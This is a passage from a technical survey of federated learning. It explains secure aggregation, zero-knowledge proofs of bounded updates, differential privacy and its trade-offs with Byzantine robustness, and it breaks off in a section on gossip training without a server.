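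If C drops out before sending its number, A's and B's numbers add up to 9 modulo 100 instead of 13. The masks they shared with C, 77 and 19, no longer cancel, so the server has to recover and subtract them.

Participants prepare for this by splitting their secret keys into shares and giving one to each of the others. To let any two hospitals recover the secret 4, for example, C could choose the line 4 + 3x and hand out its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 10 and 13. Two points determine the line and therefore its height at zero, while a single point is compatible with every secret. A curve of higher degree raises the number of shares required, t. (Real systems do this in modular arithmetic too.)

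This creates a new danger if C is merely slow. Once the server has recovered 77 and 19, it can add them to C's late message of 1 and get 97, which represents C's update of −3. Each participant therefore adds another random mask of its own and splits that into shares as well. At the end, the server must request only key shares for participants that dropped out and only shares of the extra mask for those that did not. Honest participants never reveal both kinds for the same participant.

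A malicious server could tell some participants that C has dropped out and others that it has not. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), the first version of the protocol, sets t above half of the participants for an honest-but-curious server. It raises t to two-thirds if the server lies about dropouts, and to four-fifths if the server can also read some participants' memory. A higher t allows fewer genuine dropouts. The 2017 version adds a round in which participants sign the list of those still taking part and check each other's signatures. This requires reliable identities, because otherwise the server could invent participants.

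### Why hidden updates are hard to filter

Masks hide false updates as well as honest ones. The original protocol also does not guarantee a correct sum, because a participant can use masks that don't match its partners'. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) point out in *RoFL* that mismatched masks can change the sum to any value.

The server could in principle apply a robust rule to encrypted updates, but this takes a lot of computation. Encryption that supports only addition is fairly fast and is enough for an average, but not for the comparisons in a median or the squared distances in Krum. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any calculation on encrypted data, but *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is often at least 85 times slower than the addition-only kind.

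Comparing hidden values takes a lot of computation because the program's steps must not reveal anything about them. An ordinary program comparing 7,000 with 2,000 can stop at the first digit. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) explains that a program working on hidden data must always take as many steps as the worst case requires, since stopping early would show where the numbers differ. Sorting 1,000 values takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, so doing this for each parameter of a million-parameter model takes about ten billion comparisons per round, each covering every bit.

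### Proving that an update is within a limit

A length limit is easier to enforce, because the server can check each update separately. The participant supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the hidden update is within the limit and reveals nothing else about it.

In RoFL, participant i sends a commitment to each entry w of its update:

$$C_i=g^{w}h^{r}.$$

Here g and h are public, and r is the participant's mask. The commitment hides w, but the participant cannot later claim that it contained a different value. Multiplying the commitments of all participants gives a commitment to the sum of their entries, so the server can check that the masks match. If they don't, it abandons the round.

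The participant then proves that every entry lies in the permitted range. To limit the length of the whole update, it also commits to the squares of the entries and proves that their sum is small enough. The range proof is still needed because the arithmetic is modular, so the square of a large entry can wrap round to a small number. Modulo 97, for example, 14² = 196 leaves a remainder of 2, so a forbidden entry of 14 would add only 2 to the sum.

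For an update of 8,192 entries with an 8-bit limit on each, computing the proof took 5.5 seconds and checking it took 0.57 seconds. The commitments and proof took up about 1.6 MB, compared with 8 KB for the entries alone. Computing the proof took between 208 seconds and 4.7 hours with other combinations of encryption and proof system that Lycklama and colleagues tried.

If the server limits only the size of individual entries, it can save work by checking a random sample of them, chosen after participants have sent their commitments. If 1% of an update's entries are too large, a sample of 500 misses all of them less than 1% of the time. Sampling does not work for a limit on the update's total length, because a single oversized entry can make the sum of squares wrap around.

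The server also has to choose the limit without seeing any updates. In the method of Lycklama and colleagues, participants report the lengths of their updates, and the server sets the limit to 1.5 times the median. The median tolerates false reports from fewer than half of the participants, so participants don't have to prove that their reports are true.

In EIFFeL, each participant splits its whole update into shares, and the other participants jointly verify it. This allows almost any check on a single update, but assumes that too few participants collude to reconstruct it. The two ACORN protocols produce smaller proofs than RoFL. ACORN-detect stops when it finds cheating, while ACORN-robust identifies the cheaters and removes their updates. The comparison below is from *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025), and C is the size of a committee of participants.

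| System | What it can check | Participant's computation grows with | Rounds of messages | Completes despite cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | Almost any condition | dn² | 4 | Yes |
| RoFL | Size limits | d log n | 6 | No |
| ACORN-detect | Size limits | d log n | 7 | No |
| ACORN-robust | Size limits | d log n + log² n | 6 + a term in log n | Yes |
| Armadillo | Size limits | d + C; n + C for committee members | 3 | Yes |

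### How Armadillo saves rounds

Armadillo, first published in November 2025 and since revised, reduces the problem of adding long updates to one of adding short keys. In the outer layer, each participant encrypts its update $x_i$ with a secret key $s_i$:

$$y_i=As_i+e_i+\Delta x_i \pmod q.$$

A is a public matrix, $e_i$ is a small random error and Δ is a scaling factor. Adding the encrypted updates gives an encryption of the summed updates under the sum of the keys.

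Take A = 37, Δ = 100 and q = 1,000. One participant has an update of 2, a key of 11 and an error of 1, so it sends 407 + 1 + 200 = 608. Another has an update of 3, a key of 20 and an error of −2. It sends 740 − 2 + 300 = 1,038, which wraps to 38. The server adds these to get 646. If it learns that the keys add up to 31, it subtracts 37 × 31 = 1,147 and gets 499 modulo 1,000. Rounding to the nearest hundred removes the errors and leaves 500, so the updates add up to 5. (Such small numbers offer no security.)

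The inner layer recovers the sum of the keys, each of which has only 256 entries however long the update is. Each participant splits its key into shares for a committee of other participants, whose members add up the shares they receive and send the totals to the server. If a participant drops out before sending an update, there are no leftover masks to remove. The server can recover the sum even if some committee members disappear or lie.

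Participants prove that they encrypted correctly, that the shares match the key and that the update is within the limits. A committee member who receives a bad share can send the server a complaint with evidence. The server then tells the committee to leave out the participant who sent the bad share, so that all members add up shares from the same participants.

Using fewer rounds also allows each round to be shorter. The server waits a fixed time in each round and treats late participants as dropouts. If a protocol tolerates 10% dropouts in total, it may lose 3.3% per round over three rounds but only 1.1% over nine, so with nine rounds the server has to wait longer in each. In Ma and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 participants, Armadillo needed 12 seconds per round, while ACORN-robust needed 22.5 to 25.5 seconds and took 9 to 13 rounds. Total times were 37 to 55 seconds for Armadillo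 and at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN-robust, which made Armadillo 3.9 to 8.9 times as fast. However, Armadillo's participants do about 1.6 times as much computation. Nobody had implemented ACORN-robust, so its computation figures are estimates.

In tests, a participant needed 15 seconds on one thread of a recent Apple processor for an update of about 16,000 entries, the largest size tested. If the time keeps growing in proportion to the update's size, a million parameters would take about a quarter of an hour per round. Ma and colleagues exclude large language models from the design's scope. The committee needs at least 256 members, so the system suits a large network of phones but not a handful of hospitals.

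Armadillo's privacy guarantee assumes an honest-but-curious server. A malicious server could attach a wrong commitment to an honest participant's share, and the resulting complaint would reveal that share. The RoFL and ACORN-detect papers claim privacy against malicious servers, but Ma and colleagues found no formal proof that covers their validity checks, and argue that the usual proof technique fails once those checks are included.

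### Several servers, groups and trusted hardware

If several servers take part, each participant can split its update into random shares and give one to each server. An update of 5 might become 42 and 63, which add up to 5 modulo 100. Servers can add shares on their own, but they need to exchange messages to multiply or compare hidden values. Together they can compute a distance-based rule or another robust check. The updates stay hidden unless enough servers collude to combine their shares. The assumption that they won't is hard to justify when one company owns all the servers, but more plausible when different hospitals run them.

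*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to test each update on other participants' private data. Several computing parties jointly calculate, for example, how accurate one participant's model is on another's examples, and weight the updates accordingly. Neither the server nor any computing party sees the model or the examples. On CIFAR-10, SLVR performed up to 50% better than earlier methods against attacks adapted to the defence. It needs no public test data, which also helps when participants' data change over time. The design assumes that fewer than half of the computing parties are corrupt, and even then a malicious one may be able to stop the computation. Malicious participants can also supply misleading test data.

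ByzSFL has two servers but leaves most of the work to participants. Each participant calculates its own FLTrust weight by comparing its update with the trusted reference update, and proves that it did so correctly. The servers then only need to add encrypted updates. Fan and colleagues report that this is about 100 times faster than existing solutions. Participants need the reference update to calculate their weights, so malicious participants presumably see it too and can tailor their updates to it.

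Grouping takes fewer computing resources. The server assigns participants to groups at random, runs secure aggregation within each group and applies a robust rule to the group sums. In the earlier example, nine hospitals send 1 and the tenth sends −1,009. If they form five pairs, four pairs have a sum of 2 and one has a sum of −1,008. The median sum is 2, or 1 per hospital, which is the value the nine hospitals sent.

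Larger groups hide each participant better, but one attacker spoils a whole group, as in bucketing. With groups of size s, f must be below n/(2s) to guarantee that fewer than half the groups are spoiled. A thousand phones, five of them attackers, can form 20 groups of 50, of which at most five are spoiled. Four hospitals cannot use the method, because they can form only two pairs and one attacker would spoil half of them. Grouping also assumes that the server assigns groups at random, since it could otherwise group a victim with participants it controls.

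Trusted hardware avoids most of the cryptography. Some processors have a sealed area whose memory the machine's owner cannot read, and can prove to outsiders which program runs there. Participants encrypt their updates for this program, which decrypts them and can apply any aggregation rule, including Krum or a median. Lesaignoux and colleagues cite SEAR as one such system. Participants have to trust the chip maker and assume that nobody can extract the updates through a flaw in the chip or by observing how the program uses memory.

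### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that an update's length is within the limit does not restrict the update's direction or the data used to compute it. An attacker can train on false labels, keep the update within the limit and submit a valid proof.

Lycklama and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and photographs, with one malicious participant among the 30 or 40 in every round. The length limit kept the success rate of backdoors on common inputs below 10%, but backdoors on rare inputs still worked. One made the model classify European-style sevens as ones, and another made it classify Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. They succeeded half the time after 75 and 500 rounds, respectively. An attacker could also plant such backdoors by following the training procedure exactly on false data.

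An attacker selected only once failed in these tests. Lycklama and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attacker to be selected in every round when the participants are phones, because that would require controlling more than 1% of a very large population. But if hospitals join every round, a malicious hospital can attack in every round. An operator who later discovers a backdoor has no record of individual updates with which to identify who planted it.

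The sum can also leak private data, as the recovery of whole sentences from averages showed. If the three hospitals' updates sum to 10 in one round, and A's and B's alone sum to 13 in the next, C's update was about −3, provided A's and B's have barely changed. Ma and colleagues cite work by So and colleagues that addresses such comparisons by restricting which participants the server can combine. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) instead proposes revealing only the entries of the sum that meet a threshold.

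A malicious server can also send different models to different participants. If everyone except the victim receives a model that produces an update of zero, the sum of the updates equals the victim's update. One countermeasure, cited by Ma and colleagues, ties the masks to a fingerprint of the model, so that they cancel only if everyone received the same model. In Armadillo, committee members could instead compare fingerprints and exclude participants whose model differs from the majority's.

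With only two participants, secure aggregation hides each one's update from the server but not from the other participant, which can subtract its own update from the sum.

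## Adding noise for privacy and its cost to accuracy and robustness

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but their sum and the finished model can still reveal private data. Differential privacy limits this leakage by adding random noise during training. The noise makes the model less accurate and makes malicious updates harder to detect.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one protected unit. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

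$$P[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

Item-level privacy protects a single data point, such as a patient's record, while user-level privacy protects everything that one participant contributes.

If δ is negligible, ε limits how certain an attacker can become that a record was in the training data. An attacker who initially puts the chance at 50% can be at most $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ certain after seeing the output. This limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1, 95% for ε = 3 and 99.995% for ε = 10. It holds even for an attacker who knows every other record, and most attackers know far less.

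The parameter δ must be far below one divided by the number of records. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy even at ε = 0. With a thousand records and δ = 0.001, it would expose one record on average.

Later computation on a private output cannot weaken the guarantee, so a server can apply any aggregation rule to noisy updates. But the privacy loss accumulates over rounds. By simple addition, 1,000 rounds with ε = 0.5 each give a total of 500. Tighter accounting methods give a total that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds when ε per round is small. A value of ε is therefore informative only if it covers the whole run.

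### Clipping, noise and where to add it

Noise can hide one data point only if that point's influence is limited. Participants therefore clip each example's gradient, which means shortening it to length C if it is longer. In a batch of b examples, replacing one then changes the average by at most 2C/b. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, give the standard formula for making one step private with ε below 1. Each entry of the gradient receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation

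$$s=\frac{2C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{b\,\varepsilon}.$$

With C = 1, b = 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, s is 0.19. In a model with a million parameters, the whole noise vector then has a length of about 194, while the gradient's length is at most 1. Training can work only because the noise averages out over participants and rounds.

There are three places to add the noise:

- **At each participant.** Everyone adds noise before sending an update, so nobody has to trust the server. This is local differential privacy.
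- **At a trusted server.** The server sees the exact updates and adds noise once, to the combined update. This is central differential privacy.
- **At participants, with noise that mostly cancels.** Pairs of participants use shared secret seeds to generate opposite noise, which disappears when the server adds their updates.

Whether a trusted server or each participant adds the noise makes a large difference. Under user-level privacy, replacing one participant can change that participant's clipped update by 2C, but the average of n updates by only 2C/n. Noise added by the server can therefore have a standard deviation n times smaller than noise added by each participant. Averaging the n noisy updates reduces the standard deviation of the participants' noise by only a factor of √n, so the final noise under local privacy has n times the variance, or 100 times with 100 participants.

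### The three-way trade-off

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved a limit for item-level privacy against an honest-but-curious server. If each of n participants holds m data points and up to f participants are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2nm^2}+\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2m^2}+\frac{f}{n}\,G^2,$$

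ignoring logarithms. The error is the amount by which the honest loss exceeds its minimum, in units where data points have a length of about 1.

The first term is the error from the privacy noise alone. Over a whole run, each participant's noise has an effective variance of about 1/(ε²m²) in each of d entries, and averaging over n participants divides this by n. More rounds require more noise per round, but the noise also averages out over more rounds, so the number of rounds cancels.

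The second term is the extra error from combining privacy with robustness. A robust rule with coefficient κ allows a squared error of up to κ times the spread of honest updates. Privacy noise adds about 1/(ε²m²) to that spread in any one direction, and the best possible κ is of order f/n. The third term is the error that robustness alone adds when participants' data differ, as derived earlier.

The first term is derived from the case where all n participants hold the same dataset. The system then estimates the average of one dataset from n separately protected copies, which weakens that dataset's privacy guarantee from ε to about ε√n. Any estimate of a d-dimensional average from m records with privacy ε′ is known to have a squared error of at least order d/(ε′²m²). Setting ε′ = ε√n gives the first term.

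For the second term, the proof uses one dataset with unknown values, f datasets whose values are all −1, and n − f − 1 datasets whose values are all +1. Any f participants might be malicious, so the algorithm must be accurate for every group of n − f and cannot ignore a minority. Its output therefore yields an estimate of the unknown dataset's average, with a squared error of at most about (n − f)/(f + 1) times the algorithm's own error. But no private estimate of that average can have a squared error below order 1/(ε²m²), so the algorithm's own error must be at least of order (f + 1)/((n − f)ε²m²), which is the second term.

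The proof of the first term requires

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{1}{4\sqrt{2n\ln(m+1)}},$$

which is 0.0067 for 100 participants with 1,000 records each, far stricter than real systems use. Allouah and colleagues note that another proof technique removes this condition but gives a slightly weaker bound. The second term needs only ε below 1 and a suitable range for δ. They also built an algorithm that matches the bound up to a logarithm for strongly convex losses, and its guarantee holds for ε up to ln(1/δ), or 11.5 for δ = 10⁻⁵.

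### Why the aggregation rule decides the extra cost

The second term divided by the first is f/d, or 1 in 100,000 with 10 attackers and a million parameters. The extra loss of accuracy from combining privacy and robustness therefore looks negligible, but only for an aggregation rule that still works when noise is spread over many parameters.

Noise with variance s² in each of d entries has a total variance of ds². The guarantees for the median and the trimmed mean depend on this total, which adds a factor of d to the second term. The ratio then becomes f, so the extra error is about 10 times the error from privacy alone. It may be even higher for the median, because the median's proven coefficient does not shrink as attackers become rarer. These are upper limits on the error, and actual attacks may do less damage.

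Allouah and colleagues avoid the factor of d with a rule called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). The largest eigenvalue of a set's covariance matrix is its variance in the direction in which it varies most. SMEA examines every subset of n − f updates, picks the one for which this variance is smallest and returns its average. Its squared error is at most

$$\kappa=\frac{4f}{n-f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$$

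times the honest updates' largest variance in any direction. Privacy noise has no preferred direction, so this variance is much smaller than the total.

Even with SMEA, attackers can matter more than the ratio of 1 in 100,000 suggests. With only 90 honest updates in a million dimensions, the noise varies more in some directions than in others by chance. The proof therefore includes another effect of the attackers, of order f/n times the first term, which the formula omits because it ignores constant factors.

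SMEA is also far too slow for large groups. With 10 attackers among 100 participants, it has to compare about 17 trillion subsets. The tests in the trilemma paper used seven participants and a model with 69 parameters.

A later rule, the covariance-bound agnostic filter (CAF), finds a similar answer much faster. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, describe these steps:

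1. Give every update a weight of 1.
2. Compute the weighted mean and the direction in which the updates vary most. Remember the mean if this variance is the smallest so far.
3. Measure each update's squared distance from the mean along that direction, and divide it by the largest such distance. Reduce the update's weight by that fraction, so the most distant update drops to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights add up to less than n − 2f, then return the remembered mean.

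In the earlier example with seven participants, five honest ones sent values from 0.8 to 1.2 and two attackers sent −10. The first pass removes both attackers and leaves the honest weights between 0.82 and 0.86. The second pass records a mean of 0.998 and then lowers the total weight below 3, so CAF returns 0.998, compared with an honest mean of 1.

CAF's coefficient is 1.5 times SMEA's, and CAF needs at most 2f passes. Computing the covariance matrix exactly takes on the order of d³ operations per pass, but the tests used an approximation that takes about fnd log d operations in total.

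### The earlier view that the two aims are incompatible

In 2021, Guerraoui and colleagues had concluded that it was impractical to combine differential privacy with Byzantine robustness in large models. They used Blanchard and colleagues' definition of resilience, for which the known proofs require the spread of honest gradients to be small compared with the length of the true gradient. Privacy noise makes this spread grow with √d. For one robust rule, they could guarantee resilience only if the malicious share was at most of order

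$$\frac{b}{\sqrt d+b}.$$

The batch size b would therefore have to grow with √d to tolerate a fixed share of attackers. In the example above, the privacy noise is at least 194 times as long as the gradient.

Allouah and colleagues called the incompatibility a conjecture and noted that the condition behind it is sufficient but not necessary. A rule can fail the condition in a single round and still lead to a good model, because each participant's momentum averages the noise over many rounds. Their bound contains d, but almost entirely in the first term, which remains even when every participant is honest. The 2021 analysis also measured privacy per step, so it did not account for the privacy loss over a whole run.

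### When the server is trusted, the aims can support each other

Privacy and robustness both require that the output change little when a few inputs change. For settings with a trusted server, Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) proved in *Privacy Induces Robustness* that a sufficiently private and reliable estimator is automatically robust.

Suppose an estimator is ε-differentially private with δ = 0 and gives an inaccurate answer with probability β on clean data. Changing k records multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so an attacker who corrupts k records can raise the failure probability to at most $e^{k\varepsilon}\beta$. With ε = 0.1 and k = 50, the factor is about 148, so a failure rate of one in a million rises to at most about one in 6,700.

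Hopkins and colleagues proved the converse in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022), showing that robust estimators can be made private. If changing a few records hardly moves an estimate, a little randomness is enough to hide any one record.

Both results are consistent with the trilemma because the attackers have different powers. In these results, attackers can corrupt data, but a trusted server handles the data and adds the noise. When participants add their own noise, as in the trilemma, a malicious one can skip it and send any vector. The trilemma paper cites work by Li, Berrett and Yu showing that, even under local privacy, privacy and robustness do not interfere if attackers can change only their data and the noise is still added correctly.

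Georgiev and Hopkins' theorem does not cover typical federated training either. It applies only when δ is zero or exponentially small and the estimator fails extremely rarely, while training with Gaussian noise usually uses a much larger δ.

Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, studied training itself with a trusted server. They proved that the squared length of the final honest gradient cannot be guaranteed to fall below the order of

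$$\frac fn\,G^2+\left(1+\frac fn\right)\frac{dG^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(n-f)^2}.$$

The factor 1 + f/n, which represents the interaction between attackers and privacy, is always less than 1.5. The number of data points per participant, m, does not appear because, in the worst case, all of a participant's points are identical, so collecting more does not make the participant easier to hide.

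Their algorithm, ByzULDP, applies the trimmed mean to participants' momentum and adds noise to the result. The server first mixes each submitted vector $m_i$ with the previous noisy result $\tilde R$:

$$M_i=\beta\tilde R+(1-\beta)\,m_i.$$

The term $\beta\tilde R$ is the same for everyone and is already private, so only the second part needs protection. This lets the server multiply the noise by 1 − β. Shifting and scaling all inputs shifts and scales the trimmed mean in the same way, so the procedure is equivalent to adding full noise to the trimmed mean and then smoothing it over rounds. Without this smoothing, Xiang and colleagues' bound on the error grows without limit as training gets longer.

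The amount of noise a trusted server must add also depends on how much one participant can change the aggregation rule's output. Suppose 501 participants send 0 and 500 send 1. If one participant switches from 0 to 1, the median also changes from 0 to 1, but the average changes by only 0.001. The server would need about a thousand times as much noise to hide that participant under the median as under the average. By Xiang and colleagues' formula, the trimmed mean needs only 2.2 times as much noise as the plain average when 250 of 1,000 participants are attackers.

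They tested this case on images of digits and clothing, with each participant holding two classes. Under user-level privacy, the trimmed mean consistently did best against four attacks. Of the other rules tested within ByzULDP, only centred clipping reached a useful accuracy.

The matching guarantee holds only under strict conditions. Gradients must have a fixed maximum length. For strongly convex losses, B², the part of participants' disagreement that grows with the gradient, must also be at most 1/(600κ). This limit is about 0.0004 when a quarter of participants are malicious and κ is the trimmed mean's proven coefficient. Even under these conditions, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of L/μ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature.

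### Noise that mostly cancels

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan designed CAF for CafCor, an algorithm that comes close to the accuracy possible with a trusted server but doesn't need one. Each pair of participants shares Gaussian noise that cancels in the sum, like the masks in secure aggregation, and each participant also adds a little independent noise.

Suppose the three hospitals from the masking example use this method for their updates of 5, 8 and −3. A and B share noise of 40, A and C share −25, and B and C share 10. The hospitals' independent noise values are 1, −2 and 0.

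| Hospital | Update | Shared noise | Independent noise | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +40 − 25 | 1 | 21 |
| B | 8 | −40 + 10 | −2 | −24 |
| C | −3 | +25 − 10 | 0 | 12 |

The numbers sent add up to 9, while the updates add up to 10. Masks make each message look completely random, but the noise here is limited in size, so a robust rule can still compare the messages. The independent noise stays in the sum and, unlike masks, protects it too.

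Noise shared with a malicious participant does not cancel, because that participant need not subtract its half. Each honest update thus keeps f pieces of shared noise and one piece of independent noise. Each piece has about 1/n of the variance that local privacy would require. Under user-level privacy, the errors are therefore of these orders:

- local noise: $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$,
- CafCor: $(f+1)\,d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$,
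- trusted server with no attackers: $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$.

With 5 attackers among 100 participants, the error is 6 times the trusted server's with CafCor and 100 times with local noise. If the malicious share stays at 10%, the error with local noise stays close to ten times CafCor's, however many participants join. The result also depends on CAF, because with the trimmed mean instead, the guarantee becomes f times worse than that for local noise, where f is the number of attackers.

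The privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol and does not know the seeds that honest participants share. Malicious participants may give their own seeds to the server. If at least one of them keeps its seeds secret, the noise shared with that participant acts as independent noise, so the separate independent noise is unnecessary.

Allouah and colleagues trained a network of 431,080 parameters with 100 participants, 5 of them using the attack from A Little Is Enough. When the attackers did not collude with the server, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on digits and 72% on clothing. Plain averaging with a trusted server and no attackers did equally well, but local noise rarely gave more than 30%. When the attackers shared their seeds with the server, CafCor's accuracy on digits fell by 8 percentage points.

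These tests used ε between 26.4 and 39.6. For ε = 26.4, $e^\varepsilon$ is about 300 billion, so the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing. The tests show that CafCor performs well for a given amount of noise, but not that it trains a good model under strong user-level privacy.

ByzULDP has a better bound than CafCor and was more accurate in Xiang and colleagues' tests under user-level privacy, but it requires a trusted server. CafCor is meant for participants who don't have one.

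### Dropping the assumption of bounded gradients

The guarantees for the trilemma algorithm, ByzULDP and CafCor assume that no gradient is longer than C, so clipping never changes any gradient. This assumption fails even for a simple quadratic loss, whose gradient grows without limit. When clipping does change gradients, it can move the model away from the optimum. Suppose three participants have gradients of 10, −5 and −5 at the optimum. These sum to zero, but clipping them to length 1 gives 1, −1 and −1, which sum to −1.

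*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) introduces Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, an algorithm that clips changes instead of gradients, just as EF21 compresses changes. Each participant clips the difference between its current momentum and a stored estimate of its gradient, adds noise and sends the result. The server adds a small fraction of each message to a running total for that participant and applies a robust rule to the totals. As the estimates improve, the differences shrink and clipping alters them less.

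The proof needs only smooth losses and gradient noise without heavy tails. Up to constants and logarithms, the average squared gradient is at most R + R^(2/3), where

$$R=\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt{n-f}\,\varepsilon}+\sqrt{\frac fn}\,\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}+\sqrt{\frac fn}.$$

With 10 attackers among 100 participants, the second term, which covers the combined effect of privacy and attacks, is three times the first, which covers privacy alone. Islamov and colleagues call their analysis essentially tight because the bound has the same form as the trilemma. However, their combined term contains d and the trilemma's does not, so the similarity does not show that the bound is the best possible.

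The algorithm matched or beat the accuracy of the trilemma paper's training method under two attacks, in tests on digits with 20 honest participants and ε from 3 to 23. The weaker assumptions therefore did not reduce accuracy, at least on this easy task.

### When more noise makes a model generalise better

The trilemma concerns the loss on the training data. The generalisation error is the gap between that loss and the loss on new data. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) found that with local noise and SMEA, this gap first widens and then narrows as noise increases.

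The proof uses a two-phase attack. The attackers know every training record except one. They first observe honest updates to infer whether that record was used, then send malicious updates that depend on the answer. This makes the finished model depend heavily on a single record, a sign of poor generalisation. A little noise spreads out the honest updates, so the attackers can deviate further without being excluded. With enough noise, however, they can no longer tell whether the record was used, and the attack fails.

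The change occurs where ε is of the same order as $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$, which is about 3.4 for δ = 10⁻⁵. The theory gives this threshold only up to a constant factor. Boudou and colleagues say that practical privacy budgets usually fall in the range where more noise makes generalisation worse.

The predicted rise and fall appeared in simple classifiers trained by seven participants, one of them malicious, and a similar pattern appeared in a small image network. The lower bound requires convex losses and a number of parameters comparable to the number of participants, so it does not cover large networks.

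Stronger noise reduces the generalisation error but raises the training loss, and the sum of the two determines how useful the model is. A lower generalisation error alone is therefore not a reason to add noise. Even a model that has learned nothing has zero generalisation error, because it performs equally badly on training data and new data.

### Choosing ε and placing the noise

The first step in choosing a privacy guarantee is to decide what unit it protects. User-level privacy suits phones because each phone holds one person's data. For hospitals, the unit should be the patient. Item-level privacy is enough if each patient has one record, but if a patient has several, the procedure has to limit and hide their combined contribution.

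The table shows rough estimates, based on these formulas, of the error from noise for a million parameters and ε = 1. The estimates omit constants and logarithms and are in units of the squared clipping length. Values near or above 1 suggest that noise would overwhelm the training signal.

| Protected unit | Noise at each participant | Cancelling noise | Trusted server |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient; 4 hospitals with 10,000 patients each | 0.0025 | Not analysed | 0.0006 |
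| One whole hospital out of 4 | 250,000 | 125,000 (f = 1) | 62,500 |
| One phone out of 1,000 | 1,000 | 6 (f = 5) | 1 |
| One phone out of 100,000 | 10 | 0.01 (f = 100) | 0.0001 |

Four hospitals can therefore protect their patients from a curious host by adding their own noise, but they cannot hide a whole hospital's contribution, wherever the noise is added. Training across phones requires many participants and either a trusted server or a substitute for one. Doubling ε divides every figure by four. Each figure also falls in proportion to the number of parameters trained, which favours training small adapters over full models.

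*Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, by Allouah and colleagues, gives the privacy budgets in use as an ε of about 1 to 3 for groups of hospitals and below 10 for Gboard. An ε of 10 gives a weak guarantee against an attacker who knows all the other data. An organiser who cannot use a smaller ε should test how well membership inference works on the finished model, and should not describe the guarantee as strong.

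For hospitals that trust one another's software but not the host, adding noise at each hospital with ε between 1 and 3 is a sensible starting point. SMEA is practical for four hospitals with one possible attacker because the server has only four subsets to compare. It can compute each subset's eigenvalue from a 3 × 3 table of inner products between updates, which is fast even for a large model.

When the participants are phones, the operator can be the trusted party if participants and regulators accept that. The server then clips each whole update to length C before adding noise. This clipping is the same as norm bounding, so it also limits what attackers can do when they are a very small share of participants. Clipping single examples inside the participant's software does not limit attackers, because a malicious participant can skip it.

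Cryptography can reduce the need to trust the server. If the server can access only the combined update, each participant can add a small part of the noise that a trusted server would have added. This is slow with a robust aggregation rule. Allouah and colleagues cite a system that computes a trimmed mean on encrypted updates, where one aggregation for nine participants and 713,000 parameters took more than two minutes, or 39 seconds when the server sampled participants.

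CafCor's cancelling noise is best suited to dozens or hundreds of reliable participants who face an untrusted server and few attackers. With 100,000 phones, every pair would need a shared seed, about five billion in total, and each phone that dropped out would leave its partners' noise uncancelled.

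## Training over a network with no central server

Without a server, participants have to reach a common model by exchanging models with their neighbours. The pattern of links determines how fast they converge, how many attackers the network can withstand and how much private data leaks.

### How gossip reaches an average

Suppose participant i holds a value $x_i$, which may be a single number or all the parameters of a model. In each round of gossip, everyone takes a weighted average of their own value and their neighbours' values:

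$$x_i^{t+1}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}W_{ij}\,x_j^t.$$

The weights form the mixing matrix W, in which $W_{ij}$ is zero if i and j are not linked. The matrix is symmetric and each row adds up to 1, so gossip never changes the overall average.

For example, four participants on a ring might each give a weight of one third to their own value and to each of their two neighbours' values. If they start with 9, 0, 0 and 0, they hold 3, 3, 0 and 3 after one round and 3, 2, 2 and 2 after two. The values approach the average, 2.25, and the disagreement (the root mean square distance from the average) falls by two thirds each round.

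In general, each round multiplies the disagreement by at most λ, the second-largest eigenvalue of W in absolute value. (The largest is always 1 and belongs to the average, which doesn't change.) The spectral gap is 1 − λ. On a ring of at least four participants with weights of one third,

$$\lambda=\frac13+\frac23\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

Cutting the disagreement a hundredfold takes about ln 100 / ln(1/λ) rounds. The table compares several networks in which each participant gives equal weight to itself and each neighbour. A torus is a grid whose opposite edges are joined. In a hypercube, each participant has a binary number, and two participants are linked if their numbers differ in one digit. *Exponential Graph is Provably Efficient for Decentralized Deep Training* (2021) gives the hypercube's gap as 2/(1 + log₂ n).

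| Network | Participants | Neighbours each | Rounds | Models each participant sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 10 | 2 | 34 | 68 |
| Ring | 100 | 2 | 3,500 | 7,000 |
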